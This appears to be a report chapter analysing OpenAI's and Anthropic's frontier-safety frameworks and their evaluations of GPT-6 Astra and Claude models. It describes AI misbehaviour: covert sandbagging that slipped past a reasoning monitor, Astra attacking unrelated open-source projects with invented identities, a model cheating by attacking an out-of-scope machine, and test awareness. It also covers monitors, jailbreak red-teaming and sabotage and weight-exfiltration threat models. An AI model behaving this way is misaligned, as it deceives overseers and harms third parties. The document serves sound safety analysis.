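OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic later estimated that computing power and algorithms together increase effective compute 11.8 times a year, which means it doubles about every 3.4 months. Anthropic's fourfold rule would have required tests half as often. OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the scorecard. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI ignored both this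 promise and its promise to test fine-tuned versions.

### High, Critical and two kinds of test

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the list of dangers. OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets criteria similar to Meta's and evaluators can measure the ability involved. The harm must be one that nobody could cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be severe enough to kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion did not meet these criteria. OpenAI put nuclear weapons, self-replication and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test) on a separate list of research subjects.

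OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels, because they had played no part in its decisions. The remaining two are:

| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
| Cyber attacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
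| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 |

OpenAI must have strong security while developing a High model and adequate safeguards before deploying it. If the model is High in cyber, OpenAI must also protect itself against the model's misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. This makes sense especially for cyber attacks, since a model that can break into hardened systems might break into OpenAI's.

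The beta set a higher Critical level for cyber. It required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which evaluators could never have shown. The new wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is still demanding, but evaluators could plausibly show that a model meets it.

OpenAI divides its tests into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated, so staff can run them on every new model. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance that suggests the model may have reached a level. Deep dives include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outsiders. OpenAI wanted automated tests because reasoning models can gain new abilities without much extra training, so it can release models more often than it could run laboratory studies.

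The results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reads it and can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer investigation. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation but can't veto a release. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

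Version 2 has no rule tying tests to doublings of compute. Deployment is the main trigger for testing, though OpenAI also tests important agents that it uses only internally, and it may test a checkpoint during training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. This timing suits the High level, where most duties begin at deployment, better than the Critical level. A model could reach Critical partway through training, when its extra safeguards should already be in place, and OpenAI might not test it until months later.

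The framework also has no safety margin. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't add an allowance to its test results for what better elicitation might reveal. The indicative thresholds could serve as alert levels if OpenAI set them low enough, but the framework doesn't require this. OpenAI also replaced its promise of independent audits with a commitment to outside testing when it thinks a deployment warrants it. The critique calls the new commitment weaker but more honest.

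### If a rival releases a dangerous model

Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes the clause as a response to shifts in the field.

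*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report from the same week, described the clause as a sign of commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted that critics already accused OpenAI of lowering its standards to do so. The argument for the clause is that safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use an unprotected model from another developer. But the rival might fix or withdraw its model, and OpenAI's might be more capable or easier to use. If several developers adopted the same clause, the others would only have to keep their standards slightly above those of the least careful company.

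*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more favourable to the clause than its author's distrust of OpenAI would suggest. It argues that a company with such a clause may find it easier to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, and that a promise to announce the change is better than none. That seems right about the clause itself, but the ordinary procedure for approving safeguards already tells the Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without using the clause, and the duty to announce the change would not apply.

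### Two precautionary designations

OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it gave ChatGPT agent that designation for biology and chemistry as a precaution. ChatGPT agent carries out tasks by itself with a web browser and other tools. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. In June, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching the High level and that it was strengthening safeguards and security.

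OpenAI's designations in biology were still precautionary more than a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level, all of them about solving problems in laboratory work, which OpenAI believes is one of the main obstacles for a novice:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
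| 108 questions on errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Evaluators can't tell what the model would have written when it refused, so counting refusals as correct answers gives an upper limit on its score. This choice determines whether Astra crosses the threshold of 48 on the 60 questions about unwritten knowledge. Astra answered about 38 correctly and refused or avoided about 16, so it crosses the threshold only if it could have answered at least 10 of those 16 correctly. With refusals counted as correct, Astra was above three of the four thresholds, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated. OpenAI treats Astra as High while acknowledging that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

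Despite this uncertainty, the designation has practical effects. OpenAI's filters restrict dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, unless an organisation has joined a programme for vetted biologists. On the BioTIER question set, SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra's refusal rate is just above the 80% that Meta gives as an example of an adequate one.

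In February 2026, OpenAI made its second precautionary designation, treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cyber. OpenAI had relied on an internal set of hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, to assess this level, but by September it had retired both because they were saturated. Such tests can support a precautionary decision, but once every new model passes them, they can't show how far above the High level a model is.

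The High level in cyber required safeguards against both misuse and the model's own behaviour. OpenAI now blocks anyone outside a trusted access programme from searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale or building attacks that chain several flaws together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company added to these defences with each launch. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it writes, so the system can pause an answer before the user sees it.

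### The finding of 7 August

Astra was a much clearer case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI based this on expert judgement and several days of internal evaluations, but published no scores.

OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to the same announcement. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. Automated monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert security staff, who can interrupt the work. Outside testers received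 recommendations for running dangerous evaluations safely.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. The test scores were only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI had already started tightening its controls after a different group of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July.

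OpenAI deserves credit for the speed of the announcement. The results were preliminary, and a company looking for reasons to wait could have cited that and continued testing for a month without telling anyone. But OpenAI had evidently been using Astra internally before that night, and nobody outside the company can tell how long the model had had these abilities.

### The evidence for the Critical level

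OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering more evidence. One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has to write a working attack that exploits the flaw in the unfixed version. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Some of Astra's results may have come from memory. In one task, it failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been given, so it recalled another published flaw in V8 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore tested it on 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and with far less output. In the process, it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

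OpenAI also hired Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the results. The table combines Irregular's tests with two that OpenAI ran itself.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
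| FrontierCyber (Irregular): attacking real software and devices | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long attacks with many stages, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks (Irregular), average success | 51% | 52% |

Astra became far better at finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly better at the evasion tasks. That is somewhat reassuring, but only for defenders who can detect an intruder.

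The most important evidence came from a test by OpenAI's own security experts, because the Critical level concerns attacks on real, hardened systems without human help. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could intervene for safety and check results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts noticed that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

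In a second trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the core of a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. Together, the two trials come much closer to testing the danger described in the framework than any benchmark does. They also show that a small error in a test could have exaggerated the result if the experts had not checked which defences were active.

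Irregular's findings are harder to reconcile with the designation. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in several products, including a common database system and a mobile phone, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's example of a browser attack worked with the browser's sandbox turned off, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's experts may have succeeded where Irregular did not because they gave Astra more time or more agents. FrontierCyber's difficulty labels are also only predictions, and they were fairly inaccurate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 17% of the challenges marked hard and 14% of those marked easy.

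The framework requires unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". One browser and one operating system are hardly "many", even with the additional flaws that Astra found in other tests, so OpenAI extrapolated from two very strong results. That was probably the right decision. Waiting for successful attacks on ten more hardened products before adding safeguards would have been unreasonable, and the framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to weigh all the evidence together. Still, the September designation relied more on judgement than its confident wording suggests.

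### The levels OpenAI ruled out

Astra did not reach the Critical level in biology, scoring below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests for that level. The tests ask the model to predict the outcomes of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra came closest on a test about engineering a harmless virus, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was almost exactly the same. OpenAI consulted outside experts on the thresholds, which it calls preliminary. It previously used three tests for this level and has replaced two of them. It had found a flaw in one of those two, where the name of a variable revealed to some versions of the model that only one of five answers was correct.

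OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. In one test, the model had to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78%. OpenAI says this is below its threshold, but the system card's discussion of the test doesn't state the threshold.

These conclusions assume that Astra did not deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". OpenAI tested how well the model could hide sandbagging by instructing it to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly and conceal this. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra. There is no evidence that Astra sandbagged in the biology or research tests, and it plainly did not in the cyber tests. But a low score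 from Astra is weaker evidence of limited capability than the same score from its predecessor, and the framework recommends using a cautious upper estimate of capability when a model may be sandbagging.

### What the Critical designation changed

Internally, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, and restricted who could open them. A new version must now pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and its use is then limited for a period before it becomes widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused or delayed some training, and restarted the largest affected run on 28 August.

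OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, but restricted access to its cyber abilities more tightly than to the rest of the model. A small group of testers got access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to defenders through a service called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw, compared with 92% for Astra with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI still blocks most advanced requests outside the service's purpose, and Astra fully completed 3.5% of those requests.

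The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on who gets access to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI verifies applicants, requires stronger account security from individual members and restricts access for high-risk organisations and places. The capability tests cannot show whether these checks work, and one stolen account could give an attacker much of what the standard filters block.

For everyone else, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. On a fixed set of cyber prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because attack programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attack program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more credible. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version that also refuses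 most requests that could serve either defense or offense.

OpenAI tested the complete set of safeguards by trying to break it. Its own red team could read the model's reasoning and the filters' internal rules, which attackers can't see. The team found new jailbreaks that produced help with building attacks, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes considerable effort, but OpenAI doesn't claim that nobody will break them.

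The last new layer is a monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. It reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model works for customers, and can stop a task that appears to go beyond the user's instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user can then review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. For some API requests, however, the monitor can only send an alert. Because it works alongside the model instead of approving each step in advance, a harmful action can happen before it responds.

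### Whether a Critical model may be released

The framework does not forbid the release of a Critical model. Under the beta, OpenAI could deploy any model whose safeguards brought its rating down to medium. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as at deployment. Following this wording in its case for releasing Astra, OpenAI identifies two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious users or through unauthorised actions of its own. OpenAI argues that refusals, filters and limited access address the first risk, that better alignment and monitoring address the second, and that its tests show these safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership approved the release.

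The table of thresholds sets a stricter rule. For each Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 describes such standards only for High. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but when it announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, it already suspected that Astra had reached that level.

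OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and the largest runs for longer, but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It could argue that the duty to halt did not yet apply in August, because it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. It could add that its 1 September statement specifies the safeguards a Critical model needs. These safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking hardened critical systems with Astra, and rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model.

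These aims are sensible, but they aren't much of a standard, because OpenAI doesn't state how much effort a jailbreak should require, how quickly the monitor must respond or how often it may fail. OpenAI published them in the same statement as its conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and cited no fuller standard. The sentence about halting is presumably meant to make the company set a standard before it has a finished model it wants to sell. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out the underlying weakness in 2025, objecting that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" would be the right requirement for any level of danger and therefore commits OpenAI to very little.

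A separate dispute concerns whether the evidence supports OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason is a test in which a model faces extremely difficult hacking tasks and can cheat by attacking a machine outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that machine in 55.4% of attempts at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did.

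Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement left out contrary independent findings. Britain's AI Security Institute had put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 attempts, the model attacked open-source projects unrelated to its task, sometimes by inventing identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it made such attacks in 2 of 500 attempts.

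OpenAI included these findings in the system card, but most people read only the announcement. The findings are also hard to interpret, because Astra often suspected that the exercise was a simulation and might behave better when the targets are real. The favourable results are just as uncertain. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on the reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

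The case for release is therefore stronger on misuse than on the model's own behaviour. For misuse, OpenAI has red-team results, tight limits on access and the ability to close accounts. For the model's own behaviour, it relies first on alignment tests, which the model often recognises as tests, and then on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, which Astra can control better than earlier models could. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decides whether that is sufficient, and outsiders have no stated level of assurance to check the decision against.

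## Anthropic's risk reports and the limits of its tests

When GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, OpenAI had not yet written a safeguard standard for models at that level. Anthropic had similarly left its safety levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. In February 2026, it stopped trying to define them and rewrote its policy. Anthropic no longer promises a fixed set of safeguards for each future level of ability, or a pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on the overall danger from its models and whether their benefits justify that danger.

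### Why Anthropic stopped defining safety levels

Anthropic considers the earlier versions a partial success. Its staff built better classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also hoped that the thresholds would help people agree about the danger. If a model crossed one, the company could show its evidence to governments and competitors and ask them to act too.

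This mostly failed, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so the company couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low or that it was high. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial with novices, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such a trial ends. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, as it had for Claude Opus 4, but its uncertainty about its own models makes it hard to persuade others to accept burdens because of them.

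The higher levels also looked unachievable for one company. Anthropic had expected them to include protection against the most capable state hackers. It cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which describes that degree of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. American policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would undermine the purpose of its own policy.

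The last reason was that if one developer pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise in anticipation of the problem.

The argument about state hackers is a good reason not to promise ASL-4 security. Ambiguous results are a weaker reason for the rewrite, because Anthropic's 2024 rule already required safeguards whenever the company couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold. That rule had worked internally, although the ambiguity weakened Anthropic's case to outsiders.

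### What evaluations are for in version 3

The policy now lists four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic describes the threshold, what it plans to do, and what it thinks the industry should do. The industry recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not name tests in advance because it thinks nobody can yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

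In a risk report, Anthropic must describe how each kind of harm could happen, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits of its work justify that risk. Evaluations are one kind of evidence in this argument, along with monitoring records, security controls and experience with earlier models. A high score on a dangerous-capability test used to require a set of safeguards. Now it makes one part of the argument harder to defend, and Anthropic can compensate by showing that another part is strong.

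Anthropic estimates two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is what its own systems add to the risk from other companies' models, and absolute risk is what would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. If Anthropic finds the absolute risk high but continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

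Version 3 has no equivalent of the old rule that required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, is such an analysis of a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. These rules cover more than a fixed schedule would, because a powerful model's risks could otherwise go unanalysed for months until the next report. But they depend on Anthropic's own judgement of what is significant, whereas an outsider with the right data could have checked a fourfold increase.

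Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reader can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The reviewer sees nearly everything, has 30 days to comment, and can publish criticism. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review when the rule doesn't require one. Unless it does, Anthropic can publish a heavily redacted report on a model below the research threshold without any outside check.

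### A pause that depends on competitors

Under the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new commitments apply in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
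| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety for its own highly capable models, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to a pause in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but its employees could not hold it to that.

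The first commitment is also hard to trigger because Anthropic needs clear evidence about what its competitors will soon have, and companies don't announce every model they train. Anthropic itself kept a model called Model 2 for internal use, which the public learned about from its August risk report. A competitor deciding whether it had a significant lead could easily have missed Model 2.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the policy now depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time and nothing in its table of safeguards seems likely to bind it. The commitments he considers most important are the regular reports, the approvals that senior staff and the board must give, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic explicitly does not treat the roadmap's goals as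 hard commitments, though it accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the ambitious security research projects on its first list and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy after advocating it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he acknowledges that many people understood the old policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. He thinks some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and he welcomes the reports, the roadmap and the move towards outside review.

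Karnofsky is probably right that a rule can waste effort, as Anthropic's three-month testing deadline did. A company might drop a particular deadline or standard for that reason, but it doesn't justify dropping the promise to pause. Version 3 treats most situations as exceptions, when Anthropic could have kept the promise and added a last-resort exception for dangerous competitors, as METR's original proposal allowed.

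### When AI research counts as automated

Both the review requirement and the first two commitments on competitors depend on the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defines this threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic reworded this definition in April and again in July.

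The July version sets out two ways to cross the threshold. In the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect. This progress must also be double the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

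A footnote in the policy explains what "double" means. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, effective compute would then grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year, not 18.

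This is a demanding test of automation, because AI researchers can improve algorithms quickly but can't build data centres at the same speed. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its normal speed for overall progress to double. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that computing power was growing 4.2-fold and algorithms 2.8-fold, and at those rates algorithmic progress would have to run at about 3.4 times its normal speed.

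The footnote also distinguishes faster progress from more productive researchers. Researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to finish and share a limited supply of chips. A company could therefore double its researchers' output without coming close to 81-fold growth.

Under the July revision, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI only prevented a slowdown, because it would expect the existing trend to continue and not to accelerate. Suppose researchers have used up the easy ideas, so algorithms would improve only 1.5-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep the improvement at threefold. Algorithmic progress is then 2.7 times as fast as it would have been without the tools (ln 3 ÷ ln 1.5), yet the overall pace hasn't changed. Anthropic wants to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones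 at an increasing pace, and admits that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

The clarification is reasonable if the only worry is runaway growth. But when models do most of a company's research, fewer people may understand or check the work, even if the pace of research is unchanged. The policy's separate threshold for misaligned systems covers some of this risk, but reaching it does not make outside review mandatory.

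### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

The first risk report, published with version 3, had to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relied on an easier comparison. If the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it surely couldn't replace the whole research staff. The trouble was that most of the tests no longer supported even this:

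| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark | 21.24 solved on average |
| First internal suite: speeding up machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the top score on most tasks |
| Second internal suite: small versions of Anthropic's own research tasks | 0.613; a score below 0.6 would have ruled out entry-level ability |
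| Comparison of successive models to detect faster progress | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | According to Anthropic, nobody thought the model met the threshold |

Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, but this didn't mean that it could do a researcher's job. Many of the test tasks have a clear goal and a quick score, while a researcher has to decide over weeks which problems are worth solving. Anthropic thought that the model might be approaching entry-level staff on well-defined tasks, but not on the rest of the job. It had no good test for the rest, so it asked its employees for their judgment.

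The main question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could within three months serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Employees said it had a lot of "raw power" but couldn't manage an ambiguous task for a week, set priorities or revise a plan when it learned something new. They estimated that it made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, or twice as much work done.

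METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in the survey. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic's report concluded that the risk was "very low", but a 40% chance would be far higher than that.

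Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the original question, but Anthropic counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant error, but it dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

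METR found no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. A milder bias is harder to rule out, because if employees on both sides had misread the question, follow-ups with only one side could move the total in only one direction. The survey's framing may have had a similar effect. Its title referred to its role in deciding whether ASL-4 applied, and the label above the main question mentioned abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

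METR also doubted that employees' judgments would be accurate. Developers in its earlier experiments had been poor at estimating how much AI affected their work, and some of Anthropic's respondents may have spent little time with the new model. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking more direct signs of faster research, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

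Another objection, raised by METR, is that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. A model might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. Even if every answer was accurate, the survey could have ruled out a drop-in replacement for a researcher without detecting this speed-up.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. This makes its agreement less useful as a precedent, because Anthropic won't have months of public use to draw on when it decides whether to release a model, and will never have such evidence for a model it doesn't release.

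The review ran from 6 March to 27 April and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced by the time the review ended. The review was also not yet an independent check, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use this right or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Arguing that a model won't commit sabotage

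METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage, a more direct danger. Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might plant a hidden flaw in security software or distort research on the safety of its successor.

In a pilot report for Anthropic in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible for the models then in use. The report (Anthropic, 2025) concentrated on Claude Opus 4 and excluded lesser faults such as flattery or cheating on programming tests. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman describes how the team defended a few dozen small claims and combined them into an argument about each of nine ways sabotage could happen. METR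 reviewed the pilot, but had to assume that Anthropic answered many of its questions in good faith.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and the company used a similar argument in its first full risk report. It has four main parts:

1. Experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them give little reason to expect a model with dangerous, consistent goals.
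2. Alignment tests found no such goals.
3. The model isn't capable enough to undermine those tests.
4. It can't do much complex reasoning without writing it down, and is unreliable at long tasks.

Anthropic then considered eight ways the model could cause harm, including planting code that would help a later model, poisoning training data and copying its own weights to an outside computer. For each, Anthropic weighed the chance that the model would try it against the chance that staff or monitors would catch it.

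METR reviewed the February version and a revised one from March, with access to the full text. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. METR also judged whether Anthropic's redactions were appropriate, which nobody could do from the public version.

Anthropic also examined altered versions of its models. A variant of Opus 4.6 that refused fewer requests became significantly more cooperative when told in its instructions that it had already escaped with its weights. It also favoured itself slightly more and made up more facts. Anthropic saw mild cause for concern but little sign of hidden or severe misalignment. The variant's behaviour suggests that an alignment result for one version of a model doesn't necessarily apply to a slightly retrained one.

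The most fragile part of the argument is the claim that the model can't undermine the tests. Anthropic must defend its evidence about the model's intentions with evidence that the model lacks certain abilities. As models improve, both kinds of evidence become more doubtful.

### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, make it less reassuring when a model fails a capability test. They cast little doubt on an ability that the model has shown. Astra, for example, couldn't have been pretending when it broke out of a browser's protections.

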